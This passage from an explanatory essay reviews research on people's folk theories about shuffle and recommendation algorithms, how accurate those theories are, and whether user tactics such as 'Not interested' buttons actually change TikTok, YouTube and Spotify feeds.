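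People had suspected Apple's iPod of the same thing years before. *Does Your iPod Really Play Favorites?* (Froelich, Duckworth and Culhane, 2009) reviews research in which people made up series of coin tosses, switching between heads and tails too often and including too few runs of two or three. People expect even a short random series to look balanced, so a run looks like evidence of a rule.

Another mistake is to work out the odds of the wrong event. The journalist Steven Levy, who had over 3,000 songs, let software pick about 120 of them at random for a small iPod and found three tracks from one album among them. This "seemed to defy the odds", he wrote. For any particular 12-song album, the chance is only about 1%. But Levy would have been just as surprised by three tracks from any other album. With 250 albums of 12 songs each, the chance that at least one supplies three or more tracks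 is 94%. Similarly, in a group of 25 people, the chance that somebody shares your birthday is below 7%, but the chance that at least two people share one is over 50%.

Songs also mean something to the people who own them. Froelich and colleagues point out that a coincidence surprises people more when it is personal. People remember personal coincidences better, just as they remember an advertisement that matches a conversation, so they seem to happen too often.

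The researchers also tested real iPods. They shuffled a 240-song playlist 100 times for each of three artists and counted how many of the artist's songs came among the first 60. In two more tests of 200 shuffles each, they checked whether the iPod favoured recently added songs or songs bought from Apple, as some owners believed. All five results were consistent with a random order, although tests of this size could miss a slight bias.

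Levy's complaint about Steely Dan was harder to explain as chance. The band had recorded about 50 of his songs, and he said it always seemed to come up two or three times in the first hour. In a random order, that should happen in only about 4% of shuffles, taking an hour as 20 songs. But Levy hadn't kept count, so nobody can tell whether the iPod really played the band that often or whether he mostly noticed when it did.

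## How well do people understand these systems, and why do wrong theories last?

Froelich and colleagues could test a suspicion about the iPod by shuffling the same playlist hundreds of times and counting the results. Nobody can replay a feed like that, so most people never find out whether their theory about it is right. Researchers studying how well people understand their feeds have mostly just asked them.

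In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 53% of US adults on Facebook said they did not understand why some posts appeared in their feed and others didn't. In a 2015 laboratory study by Eslami and colleagues, 62.5% of participants had expected to see every post. The two figures are not comparable, because Pew asked people to judge their own understanding. Someone who wrongly believed that Facebook showed her every post could have told Pew that she understood the feed.

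### Confidence without knowledge

In *Confident kids, cautious elders*, Chung (2026) surveyed 1,205 US adults of all ages. Chung asked them to rate how well they understood the way algorithms select, rank and personalise content, then measured their awareness of how such systems filter content, make automated decisions, use data and introduce bias. Younger people rated their understanding significantly higher than older people did, but awareness was about the same in every age group.

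Chung calls the gap between the two measures "algorithmic knowledge confidence". Suppose a student and her grandfather both score 3.5 out of 5 for awareness, but she rates her own understanding at 4.5 and he rates his at 2.5. She is overconfident and he is underconfident, each by one point. On average, young adults in the survey were overconfident and older adults were underconfident.

Research also suggests that older people know more than they claim. Information Matters' *When YouTube Meets Grandma* (2025) reports that most of the older YouTube users in one study knew that algorithms decided what they saw. They could name clues the system used, such as what they watched, searched for and subscribed to. Some had noticed that clicking on gardening tutorials brought more of them the next day, or that the homepage changed when they switched from a phone to a tablet.

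Chung argues that young people are confident because they mistake familiarity for understanding. Something people meet every day feels easy to follow, so they assume they know how it works. Chung cites Pew figures showing that 63% of Americans aged 18 to 29 use TikTok, compared with 12% of those aged 65 and over. In the survey, the more platforms people used daily, the more their self-rating exceeded their awareness, and this accounted for a meaningful share of the link between age and overconfidence. Chung notes that a survey taken at one moment can't prove that heavy use causes overconfidence.

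The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described a similar effect in 2002 and called it the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, then to explain in writing how the devices worked. Many people lowered their ratings after trying. A person can scroll through a feed for years without having to explain why one video followed another.

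### What the surveys agree on, and what they miss

Other surveys disagree about whether frequent users know more. Chung (2025), in *When knowing more means doing less*, found that young Americans who used social media more frequently knew less about its algorithms. Each additional point on the five-point scale of use was associated with about a quarter of a point less awareness. Ren and Jiang (2026), in *The impact of social media usage on algorithmic literacy among Chinese adults*, found that frequent users were more aware. Use also predicted awareness in an earlier study of two countries, Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum's *Attitudinal and behavioral correlates of algorithmic awareness* (2023).

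| Survey | Who answered | Age | Heavier social media use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum | 990 people in the US and 1,117 in Germany | Linked to awareness | Linked to awareness |
| Chung, 2025 | 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 | No significant link | Lower awareness |
| Ren and Jiang | 951 Chinese adults aged 18 to 45 | No link | Higher awareness |
| Chung, 2026 | 1,205 American adults | No difference in awareness | More overconfidence |

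The three surveys from 2025 and 2026 all found that age made little or no difference to awareness. Perhaps older people have caught up since the earlier survey, but the surveys also differ in country, questions and sampling. The link between use and awareness is less clear. People may learn about feeds by using them, but those who learn a lot may decide to use them less.

The way researchers measure awareness limits what any of these results can show. Chung's 2025 survey used the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness scale, which presents statements about algorithms and asks people to rate, from 1 to 5, how aware they are of each. Its four parts cover how algorithms filter content, make decisions automatically and interact with what users do, and what ethical problems they raise. Chung added a fifth part about companies' motives. The average was 3.99.

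The statements on the scale are true, so respondents can't give a wrong answer and can only claim more or less awareness. The scale therefore partly measures confidence. This seems to be less of a problem for the 2026 awareness scores, which would have risen among the young if they had measured only confidence.

The topics are also very general. Someone could know that algorithms filter her feed and still believe that TikTok listens to her conversations, or that a like always counts for more than watching to the end. A stricter test would ask about such beliefs directly, but researchers would need the correct answers to score it. For most of the detailed questions, such as how much a skip affects Spotify's recommendations, only the company has those answers.

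### Where the theories come from

People who have never read a company's explanation still form quite detailed theories. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues (2018), in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds*, interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 at and around a university in the American Midwest. Each talked about the platform they posted to most, which was Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. The interviewer wrote each factor a person mentioned on a card and asked them to arrange the cards to show how the platform chose what people saw. They then got more cards, with factors from earlier research, and could change the arrangement.

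Almost everyone (89%) drew on what they had noticed in the app. One participant's brother liked pictures of cats but kept getting videos of professional wrestling, and the participant guessed that the brother had once liked a post with the wrestler John Cena in it. An exchange student from Singapore saw no sign that Instagram put posts by friends in the US ahead of posts by friends at home, and concluded that location didn't matter. Some people reasoned from the buttons. One argued that the content of posts must matter because Facebook offers a way to say "don't show me content like this".

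These inferences are sensible, but none is conclusive. The brother might have lingered on a wrestling clip last week. The student may have interacted much more with friends in Singapore, which could have hidden a small effect of location. A button shows that a company collects a signal, but not how much weight it gives that signal.

Half the participants also used information from outside the app, mostly from friends, partners and the news. One had noticed at school that strangers' posts appeared when a friend had commented on them. Years later, a boyfriend said that Facebook filtered posts by how often you like people's posts, and the participant took this as confirmation. But the boyfriend had got the idea from a post on the discussion site Reddit. If the person who wrote that post had also just been watching a feed, the confirmation rested on much the same kind of observation as the participant's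 own. A mistaken theory can gain support this way without anyone testing it.

Everyone in the study combined several pieces of information into a larger theory, often including guesses about the company's motives. One participant thought Instagram moved celebrities up the feed because it made money from them, and put people who hadn't posted for a while at the top because it was glad to have them back.

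DeVito and colleagues classed 17 of the 28 theories as malleable, meaning people readily changed them, and eight as rigid, but couldn't classify the other three. One person with a malleable theory claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of how Facebook's feed worked, and tripled the number of factors in it when given the extra cards. One with a rigid theory rejected every new card and trusted only personal observation. People with rigid theories tended to rely on the app and their own inferences, with little input from friends or the news. The researchers didn't claim that the extra cards were correct, though, so refusing them wasn't unreasonable.

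### From "internet magic" to flowcharts

In DeVito's later study, 25 LGBTQ+ social media users completed seven weeks of written and drawn exercises, followed by interviews. All of them knew that algorithms were at work, which fits the impression that basic awareness is now common. DeVito sorted their theorising into four levels, each including the ones before it.

| Level | What the person believes | Example from the study |
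|---|---|---|
| Basic awareness | An algorithm does something | One participant called it "internet magic" |
| Causal powers | It has a particular effect | It picks which posts friends see and in what order |
| Mechanistic fragments | It weighs several specific factors | It considers comments, the type of post and whether the source is trusted |
| Mechanistic ordering | The factors fit together in a known way | If many people like a post, it goes to the top; if not, it goes to a niche audience |

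People at the first two levels hold theories like "Algorithms ruin everything", and most of the theories in earlier sections belong to the last two. People at the third level keep a list of possible factors, which they reorder and re-weight whenever something surprises them.

The levels describe how elaborate a theory is, not whether it is true. Someone with a complete flowchart of Instagram's feed may have every connection in it wrong, but her theory makes definite predictions, so she has more chances to notice when it fails.

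### Why feeds rarely prove anyone wrong

Even a person who wants to test a theory gets poor evidence from a feed. Suppose a user sees 50 videos a day, 10% of them about cooking, and taps "Not interested" on a few of the cooking videos. Suppose also that this works and cuts the share to 7%, so she now sees an average of 3.5 cooking videos a day instead of 5. Because the number varies from day to day, if she compares one day before with one day after, there is a 36% chance that she will see at least as many cooking videos as before. She may well decide that the button does nothing.

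To have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard, she would have to count about 1,350 videos before the tap and 1,350 after it. At 50 videos a day, that would take nearly two months, and she would have to keep all her other habits the same. One of DeVito's participants spends at most an hour adapting to a change in an app.

The system may also change before she has finished counting. X, for example, often adjusts its weights. Professional researchers struggle with this too. KInIT's *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok* reports that earlier tests of the app were very difficult to replicate.

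When something changes, users find it hard to tell what it was. After getting fewer reactions and comments than five years before, one of DeVito's participants wondered, "Algorithm must have changed or my friends don't get on as much?" All but three participants noticed some change in how a platform's automatic systems behaved, but in about two-thirds of cases they didn't connect the change with an algorithm. When DeVito asked specifically for changes to algorithms, slightly under half of the answers were about features, such as a new layout or button. People may blame a redesign for the effects of a ranking change because the redesign is easier to see.

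People also protect their theories by treating failures as exceptions. Nora McDonald interviewed teenagers who believed that apps like TikTok reflected them quite accurately, according to an excerpt in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024). When a video didn't fit their picture of themselves, they quickly blamed a glitch or something they had touched by accident. Either explanation may be right for a given video, but someone who explains every mismatch this way will keep believing that the app reflects her accurately.

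Other people may stop looking for evidence, such as whether a button works, because they think nothing they do matters. In Chung's 2025 survey, young adults who knew more about algorithms were more worried about misinformation but less inclined to act against it, for example by reporting it or posting a correction. Chung suggests that they had become cynical about their power to change anything, although the survey didn't measure cynicism.

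### When people can predict a feed

Some feeds are much easier to work out than others. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, with 1,250 Americans and 25 ranking algorithms. Each participant saw political Twitter posts ranked by one of the algorithms, with the top posts first and some of the lowest at the end, but was not told what the ranking was based on.

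They then practised on pairs of new posts, choosing which one the algorithm would rank higher and learning each time whether they were right. The test used more pairs, but this time they weren't told whether they were right. Someone who guessed would get about half right.

Popowski and colleagues predicted that people would succeed only if an algorithm met three conditions:

- **Available:** the idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind.
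- **Compact:** the ranking reflects a single idea, or several that people naturally group together.
- **Aligned:** the algorithm applies the idea in the way the person would.

| What the algorithm ranked by | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Most likes | None |
| Quality of writing, as judged by an AI model | None |
| Share of commas in the punctuation | Available |
| Good writing for posts with many likes, bad writing for the rest | Compact |
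| Likes, with random errors added to the counts | Aligned |

As predicted, people chose correctly more often when an algorithm met all three conditions (85%) than when it failed at least one (54%). Even the hardest algorithm that met all three (79.6%) was easier than the easiest one that didn't (61.6%). Meeting only one or two of the conditions gave no significant advantage. Technical complexity mattered much less, since people could predict an AI model's judgement of writing but not a simple count of commas.

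The mistakes help explain why the same folk theories keep coming back. When an algorithm ignored likes, replies, shares and views, 44% of participants still thought it used them. These numbers appear under every post, so they are the first thing people think of. Some participants found evidence against the idea and ruled it out, but many didn't, even though the practice questions showed them when they were wrong, a kind of correction that ordinary users never get.

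About 8% of participants also got at least 80% of the pairs right with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real algorithm. One of them put the shorter post first and scored 87%, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. In this set of posts, the shorter one often happened to rank higher. Similarly, a person who thought that replies decided the order would have scored perfectly on the algorithm that used only likes, because in every pair the post with more likes also had more replies. As with Kempton's thermostat, people have no reason to drop a theory that gives the right answer for the wrong reason.

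When a simple theory failed, more than 50 participants kept it and added factors. One started with the time of posting and, after getting some practice questions wrong, settled on time, replies, retweets and likes together. People who listed several factors almost never specified how they combined, which makes a theory hard to disprove, because they can credit time when the newer post wins and likes when the older one does. Popowski and colleagues suggest that people hold several theories about a real platform for the same reason, and pick whichever fits what they have just seen.

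Of the 1,250 participants, 133 worked out their algorithm completely or nearly so, and 125 of those 133 had an algorithm that met all three conditions. This suggests that people's wrong theories have more to do with the feeds than with carelessness. Real feeds meet these conditions poorly. X's ranking adds up several dozen predictions, so it doesn't follow a single idea. Viewing time isn't visible on the screen, and Popowski and colleagues give it as an example of a signal that doesn't come to mind.

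The experiment didn't include personalised feeds, so it doesn't show whether people can predict their own. The researchers suggest that a rough rule like "it picks what I like" may work well there. The experiment also covered only political posts, and participants spent about 20 minutes with an algorithm that never changed. Real users have months or years to learn, but their systems keep changing and they get no feedback on their guesses.

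### Explanations that leave theories alone

Platforms could correct wrong theories by telling people why they see a particular item. TikTok does this with a button labelled "Why this video". *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) connects the appearance of such explanations with regulations that require more transparency. TikTok's reasons are short. For example, a video may resemble something the user interacted with or searched for, or come from an account they follow, according to Popular Science's *TikTok to tell users the 'why' behind 'For You'*.

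A platform's explanation for a recommendation, such as "similar to content you interacted with", can be true without correcting a user's wrong theory. Suppose three friends get this explanation for the same cooking video on TikTok. One thinks likes decide what she sees, another thinks comments do, and the third thinks watch time does. All three have interacted with cooking videos, so each can take the message as official confirmation. To settle the question, the explanation would have to specify which action on which earlier video led to the recommendation.

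A writer for dot.LA, a technology news site, tried TikTok's feature and mostly got the same reasons, such as having shared related content or enjoying long videos. The writer guessed that a review of the film *Babylon* had appeared because they had sent a friend another review of it, but TikTok's explanation wasn't that specific. The writer most wanted an explanation when a video was baffling. A user with her own theory will probably have already explained such a video to herself.

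More detail doesn't always help either. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, studied the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. It isn't a recommender, but it has the advantage that people can check its rating against what they felt. The program added up scores for individual words and showed the total on a gauge. A more transparent version also coloured each word by its score.

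The program often made mistakes. It counted "thrilled" as happy in "I was not thrilled", for example. In an experiment, 41 people wrote about an emotional experience using one version or the other, and then rated the program's accuracy. Springer and Whittaker also measured how far the program's overall verdict was from each writer's own. Their statistical model gives the following ratings, where higher means more accurate:

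| Gap between the program's verdict and the writer's | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The coloured words reassured people who disagreed with the verdict, because they showed that the program had at least made an attempt and where it had gone wrong. People who agreed with the verdict rated the program lower when they saw the words, because they noticed errors that the gauge hadn't shown. One of the 12 students in an earlier study had assumed that the program calculated a ratio of positive to negative words. After seeing the coloured words, the student said, "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart."

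If feeds work the same way, a detailed explanation would be most welcome to users who are already puzzled and would unsettle those who are content with their theory. That isn't necessarily bad for them, since the student had good reason to doubt the theory. But a company that wants satisfied users has little incentive to unsettle them. Springer and Whittaker also recount an experiment in which people felt more satisfied with their news feed when it had controls that did nothing.

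People don't foresee the effect. In *Progressive Disclosure*, also by Springer and Whittaker (2018), 100 people tried both versions of the E-meter. They expected the one with coloured words to perform better, but changed their minds after using it. Some seem to have found the colours distracting. The researchers recommend starting with a simple explanation that hides possible errors, so that people can form a working rule of thumb, and giving details later. On TikTok, that might mean showing a stock reason first, then giving anyone who asks the particular videos and actions behind a recommendation, though a user who is happy with a wrong theory probably wouldn't ask.

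## Does acting on a folk theory change what you are shown?

Most people act on a theory about their own feed, though hardly anyone can prove one. In a survey of 100 people for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 92 believed that their actions affected their own future recommendations, and 57 believed that they affected other people's. Some wanted to influence what others saw. One hoped to get small creators more viewers, and eight of 20 written answers described wanting to help filter out harmful content.

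### How people try to train their feeds

One common tactic is to hide some of your tastes from the app. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had just taken part in a music experiment. Nearly half said they adjusted their behaviour on real platforms to influence what they were recommended. Some ignored things they liked, such as guilty pleasures, so that the app wouldn't offer them too many. Others used a browser's private mode or kept several accounts for different moods.

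Two interview studies show what people do about posts they don't want. Li, Kuo and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese apps such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*. Vera and Ghosh (2025) interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they had tried to get rid of for *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*.

| What people did | Users of Chinese apps (34) | TikTok users (14) |
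|---|---|---|
| Scrolled past quickly or ignored the post | 20 | 9 |
| Tapped "Not interested" | 21 | 2 |
| Blocked an account | 2 | 2 |
| Left the app or switched to another | 12 | 1 |

Li and colleagues call tactics like deliberate scrolling "intentional implicit feedback", because people use them to send the app a signal. People usually searched for something new when they wanted more variety, and pressed a button when a post offended them.

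Some tactics rested on elaborate theories. One participant avoided "Not interested", believing that if many people tapped it, the post might not reach those who needed it. Another watched a couple of videos about OpenAI and the app then flooded him with posts about AI, so he stayed away for a while and saw fewer of them when he came back. Three people switched personalisation off, then switched it on again because the feed had become dull. Another participant talked loudly about certain topics so that the app would overhear.

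Vera and Ghosh's participants also had theories about why the unwanted videos had appeared in their feeds. One man kept getting videos about antibiotics after a friend borrowed his phone to search for a health problem. Another participant suspected that a video had played over and over on an unattended phone. Both explanations are plausible, since TikTok says it relies heavily on what people do in the app.

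Music listeners often manage recommendations as part of a daily routine. *Music streaming, cultural consumption and the everyday routines of algorithm management* (Ávila Torres and Beer, 2025) draws on interviews with 36 people in Mexico in 2016 and 2017, when streaming was still new there. Ernesto, a 19-year-old student, liked to pick a song by one band on YouTube and choose among the suggestions that followed, a "chain" that ended somewhere completely different. Raúl, a graphic designer, let Apple Music choose while he drove and saved the songs he liked to a playlist for when he didn't feel like experimenting.

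Ávila Torres and Beer argue that listeners come to trust a recommender when it helps them do what they set out to do, and take back control when they expect it to fail. Pamela, who had just fallen in love, picked her own songs because a romantic song would make her start singing. What listeners could do also depended on what they paid. Maria, a student, preferred YouTube because the free version of Spotify didn't let her skip songs as she liked.

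The listeners could not tell how much their own efforts had improved the suggestions. A streaming service collects more data about people the longer they use it, so the suggestions might have improved even if they had not tried to train it.

### Believing that likes count

Cen and colleagues' experiment shows that a belief can change behaviour even when the software stays the same. They built a music player and had 750 people use it for two sessions. Before the second session, they told some people that the software learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened to each song. They asked the rest to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

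People in the first group liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, and people in the second group 6.4. Those who got no explanation fell roughly halfway between, which suggests many already assumed likes counted.

Half the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end. They used the like and dislike buttons more and skipped more songs within the first five seconds. Cen and colleagues infer that these people were sifting through songs to train the software rather than listening for enjoyment. People over 35 also changed their behaviour. But the player didn't adapt to what participants did during the session, so the experiment can't show whether the effort leads to better recommendations.

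### A test with copied accounts

Kaplan and colleagues, in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran the most careful test of whether changing your behavior on TikTok changes your feed. Accounts with different viewing histories will get different feeds whatever they do next, so the researchers copied one account's history onto several new accounts and then made the copies behave differently. They first checked that the copying worked, and found that four copies of one account got about as many cooking videos as the original.

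The main test had three stages, each 200 videos long:

1. A new account searched for a topic and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos on the For You page, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest. A baseline account skipped everything.
2. Copies of the first account went through another 200 videos. Some skipped them all, and others tapped "Not interested" on every video about the topic.
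3. Half of the copies carried on as before. The other half went back to watching videos on the topic.

The researchers did this five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. In the first stage, 44.5% of the videos were about cooking, compared with 8.5% for the baseline account. Betting also reached 44.5% and fitness 38%, compared with 1.5% each for the baseline. So people are right that searching for a subject and watching videos about it quickly brings more of them, but more than half of each feed was still about something else.

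The researchers ran a smaller test to see whether rejecting videos worked at all, using two copies of a cooking account for each behaviour.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in the next 200 |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Tapped "Not interested" on them | 4.75% |

Skipping roughly halved the number of cooking videos, and "Not interested" cut it to about the level of an account with no history. With cooking at 4.75% of videos, each account had to tap the button only nine or ten times in 200 videos. The accounts also watched each cooking video before rejecting it, so the tap outweighed the viewing. The button reduced cooking videos more than skipping did in ten of the 15 main runs, and there was no clear difference in the other five.

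The third stage tested whether the topic came back. Kaplan and colleagues counted the topic as back if the account that had resumed watching got significantly more videos on it than its twin, which was still rejecting them.

| Topic | Returned after skipping | Returned after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 runs of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

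For cooking, this is arguably what a good recommender should do, since someone who starts watching recipes again probably wants them. But someone trying to give up gambling may not want a few weak moments to bring the betting videos back. Betting returned least often, possibly because the feed contained so few betting videos that the accounts had little chance to show renewed interest.

These accounts behaved much more consistently than people do. They stuck to one topic, never liked or shared anything, and never replaced that topic with a new interest. The researchers used ChatGPT to sort the videos, and in a check it missed about a fifth of the cooking ones, so the true shares were probably somewhat higher. They also tested TikTok at only one point in time, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* warns that findings from such audits don't stay valid for long.

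The test also left out likes. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly liked videos on a chosen topic or with a chosen mood, such as sadness, which made the For You page show more of them. But it needed at least eight hours to get through 1,000 videos, and few people would spend that long training a feed.

### Why people say that nothing works

By contrast, most of Vera and Ghosh's participants had little or no success in removing unwanted videos from their TikTok feeds. Vera and Ghosh call this "algorithmic persistence". One participant deleted TikTok because it kept offering videos of women with perfect lives who got up at 5 a.m. to exercise.

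The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Nine of the 14 participants relied on scrolling away, and only two used "Not interested", which they had found hard to locate. TikTok puts the button in the share menu, or behind a long press on the video. If skipping works as well for people as it did for the accounts in Kaplan and colleagues' study, someone who skips every cooking video will still see 32 of them in the next 200 videos, instead of about 60. She may well conclude that skipping does nothing.

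Kaplan and colleagues also point out that an effect can be real but still disappointing. Nine or ten videos in 200 is a small number if they are recipes, but not if they are weight-loss videos that upset the viewer.

Other tactics failed because they were too narrow. One participant told TikTok to filter out words such as "marriage", "bride" and "engaged". Videos containing those words disappeared, but wedding videos with other hashtags kept coming. Another pointed out that each unwanted video came from a different creator, so she would have to block all of those creators.

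Vera and Ghosh also recruited people by asking what they consistently tried to avoid on TikTok. Someone who had removed a subject from their feed with a few taps would have had little reason to reply, so the interviews probably make failure look more common than it is.

### What the official controls do

People find it hard to judge which of YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations works better. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* audited the buttons and surveyed US adults who use YouTube. About 44% of those surveyed didn't know the "Not interested" button existed. People who had used the buttons rated "Don't recommend channel" as more effective (4.10 out of 5) than "Not interested" (3.42). But in the audit, "Not interested" removed far more of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage than "Don't recommend channel", which removed 49%.

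People may prefer the channel button because its effect is easy to see. In the audit, the rejected channels almost vanished, but other channels on the same subject took their place. The button therefore works for a user who only wants to get rid of one annoying channel. An earlier experiment on real people's accounts, which the paper recounts, also found "Don't recommend channel" the most effective, so users may not be wrong.

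None of the buttons significantly changed the recommendations beside a playing video. Someone who rejects a subject on the homepage and then checks those recommendations will think the button has failed.

Spotify's best-documented control lets listeners exclude a playlist from their taste profile. It began with an engineer whose Discover Weekly had become, as he put it, "Discover Sleepy", because more than 30% of his listening was music to fall asleep to. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) explains that the main recommendation systems ignore everything a listener has played from an excluded playlist, including in the past. If past plays still counted, a year of nightly white noise might go on affecting her recommendations for months. The same songs still count if she plays them from somewhere else, as when a parent excludes a children's playlist but also plays its songs from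 an album.

By October 2023, more than 20 million people had used the feature. Spotify reports that they played about 4% more music from recommendations than before and nearly 10% more music overall. It had also found gains in an experiment before launch, but it doesn't say that these figures come from that experiment. People who bother to exclude a playlist may be getting keener on Spotify anyway, and listening more is only indirect evidence that the recommendations suit them better.

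Spotify has since added more direct controls. Spotify says Premium subscribers can tap a genre at the top of Discover Weekly to get a new set of 30 songs. The editable taste profile began reaching subscribers in New Zealand in April 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Spotify tests Taste Profile for Premium users in NZ*). Spotify's *A New Era of Personalization* suggests that someone training for a marathon might use the profile to get faster songs in the morning, but reports no results.

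TikTok lets people refresh the For You page and start again, but this doesn't change their viewing habits. In Kaplan and colleagues' test, more than two-fifths of a new account's feed was cooking videos after one search, 25 videos and a further 200 in the feed. Someone who resets their feed and then watches the same things as before can expect it to fill with similar videos about as quickly.

All these controls depend on people remembering to use them. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) had 15 people use YouTube Shorts for ten days with an add-on that let them describe what they wanted to see. For some of them, the add-on also asked questions and suggested changes while they scrolled. This group revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the others, who had to remember on their own, averaged 0.14 revisions, or one change across the whole group.

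By the end, 49.3% of the videos in the prompted group's feeds were ones they wanted, compared with 20.3% for the others. The difference can't be attributed to the reminders alone, because the add-on also adjusted the prompted group's feeds automatically, partly by inserting and removing videos itself. With so few participants, the exact figures could easily have been different.

People may also leave a control alone because they don't need it. When ten people tried several ways of shaping a feed for *PILOT* (2025), only four wrote a request in their own words, because the others had already got what they wanted from the other controls. Some didn't want full control, including one who liked to have "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me".

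People can also use a control without gaining much from it. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) ran a live-platform test of a system that lets users ask for changes to their feeds in conversation. The full system reduced the content people disliked. Adding only the system's suggestion buttons raised clicks by 3.3% but didn't significantly improve the feeds.

### Does a theory have to be right?

Bucher cares less about whether a belief about an algorithm is accurate than about what it lets people do. Recommenders learn from behaviour, so people's beliefs also help to shape the software. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, people who thought that likes mattered pressed the buttons nearly twice as often as people who thought that listening time did, and a real company would have learned from those extra likes whether or not the belief was true. Ernesto could find new music without knowing how YouTube links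 one song to the next, just as Kempton's householders could keep warm without understanding a furnace.

The opposing view is that wrong beliefs waste effort, as with the person who talked loudly to a phone. They can also lead someone to give up a pleasure. Cen and colleagues assume that a strategic user weighs her enjoyment now against the recommendations she expects later. Suppose a listener would get 3 points of enjoyment from a cheesy song, but believes that playing it will bring her five more like it, each in place of a song she would enjoy 1 point more. She skips it because she expects to lose 2 points overall (3 − 5). If one play really brings only one more cheesy song, she would have come out 2 points ahead (3 − 1) by playing it. In that case she was right that plays count but overestimated how much, which made skipping the song a mistake.

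The TikTok users who scrolled away were in a similar position. They were right that viewing time counts, and skipping worked for the test accounts, but a better method took only two taps. An incomplete theory can keep people from finding what works best, just as a false one does, because a tactic that partly works gives them little reason to look for another.

Wrong beliefs can also harm other people. Some of Vera and Ghosh's participants reported videos to train their feeds because they thought a report sent a stronger signal than the other buttons. But a report also goes to TikTok's moderators, who can remove the video for everyone. Some Facebook users also found that mistaken blame can strain friendships.

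Vera and Ghosh doubt that better theories would be enough to change what people are shown. Their participants had sensible ideas and tried several tactics, but still got the unwanted videos. They suggest that people also need to expect a feed to be hard to change. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that this advice is a little too pessimistic for TikTok, at least for people who know where the "Not interested" button is and use it on every unwanted video.

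Knowing who is responsible for a recommendation can matter even when it doesn't change the feed. The man who kept getting antibiotics videos wanted to block their creators. His wife, who makes videos herself, asked him not to, because it wasn't the creators' fault that TikTok had shown him the videos.
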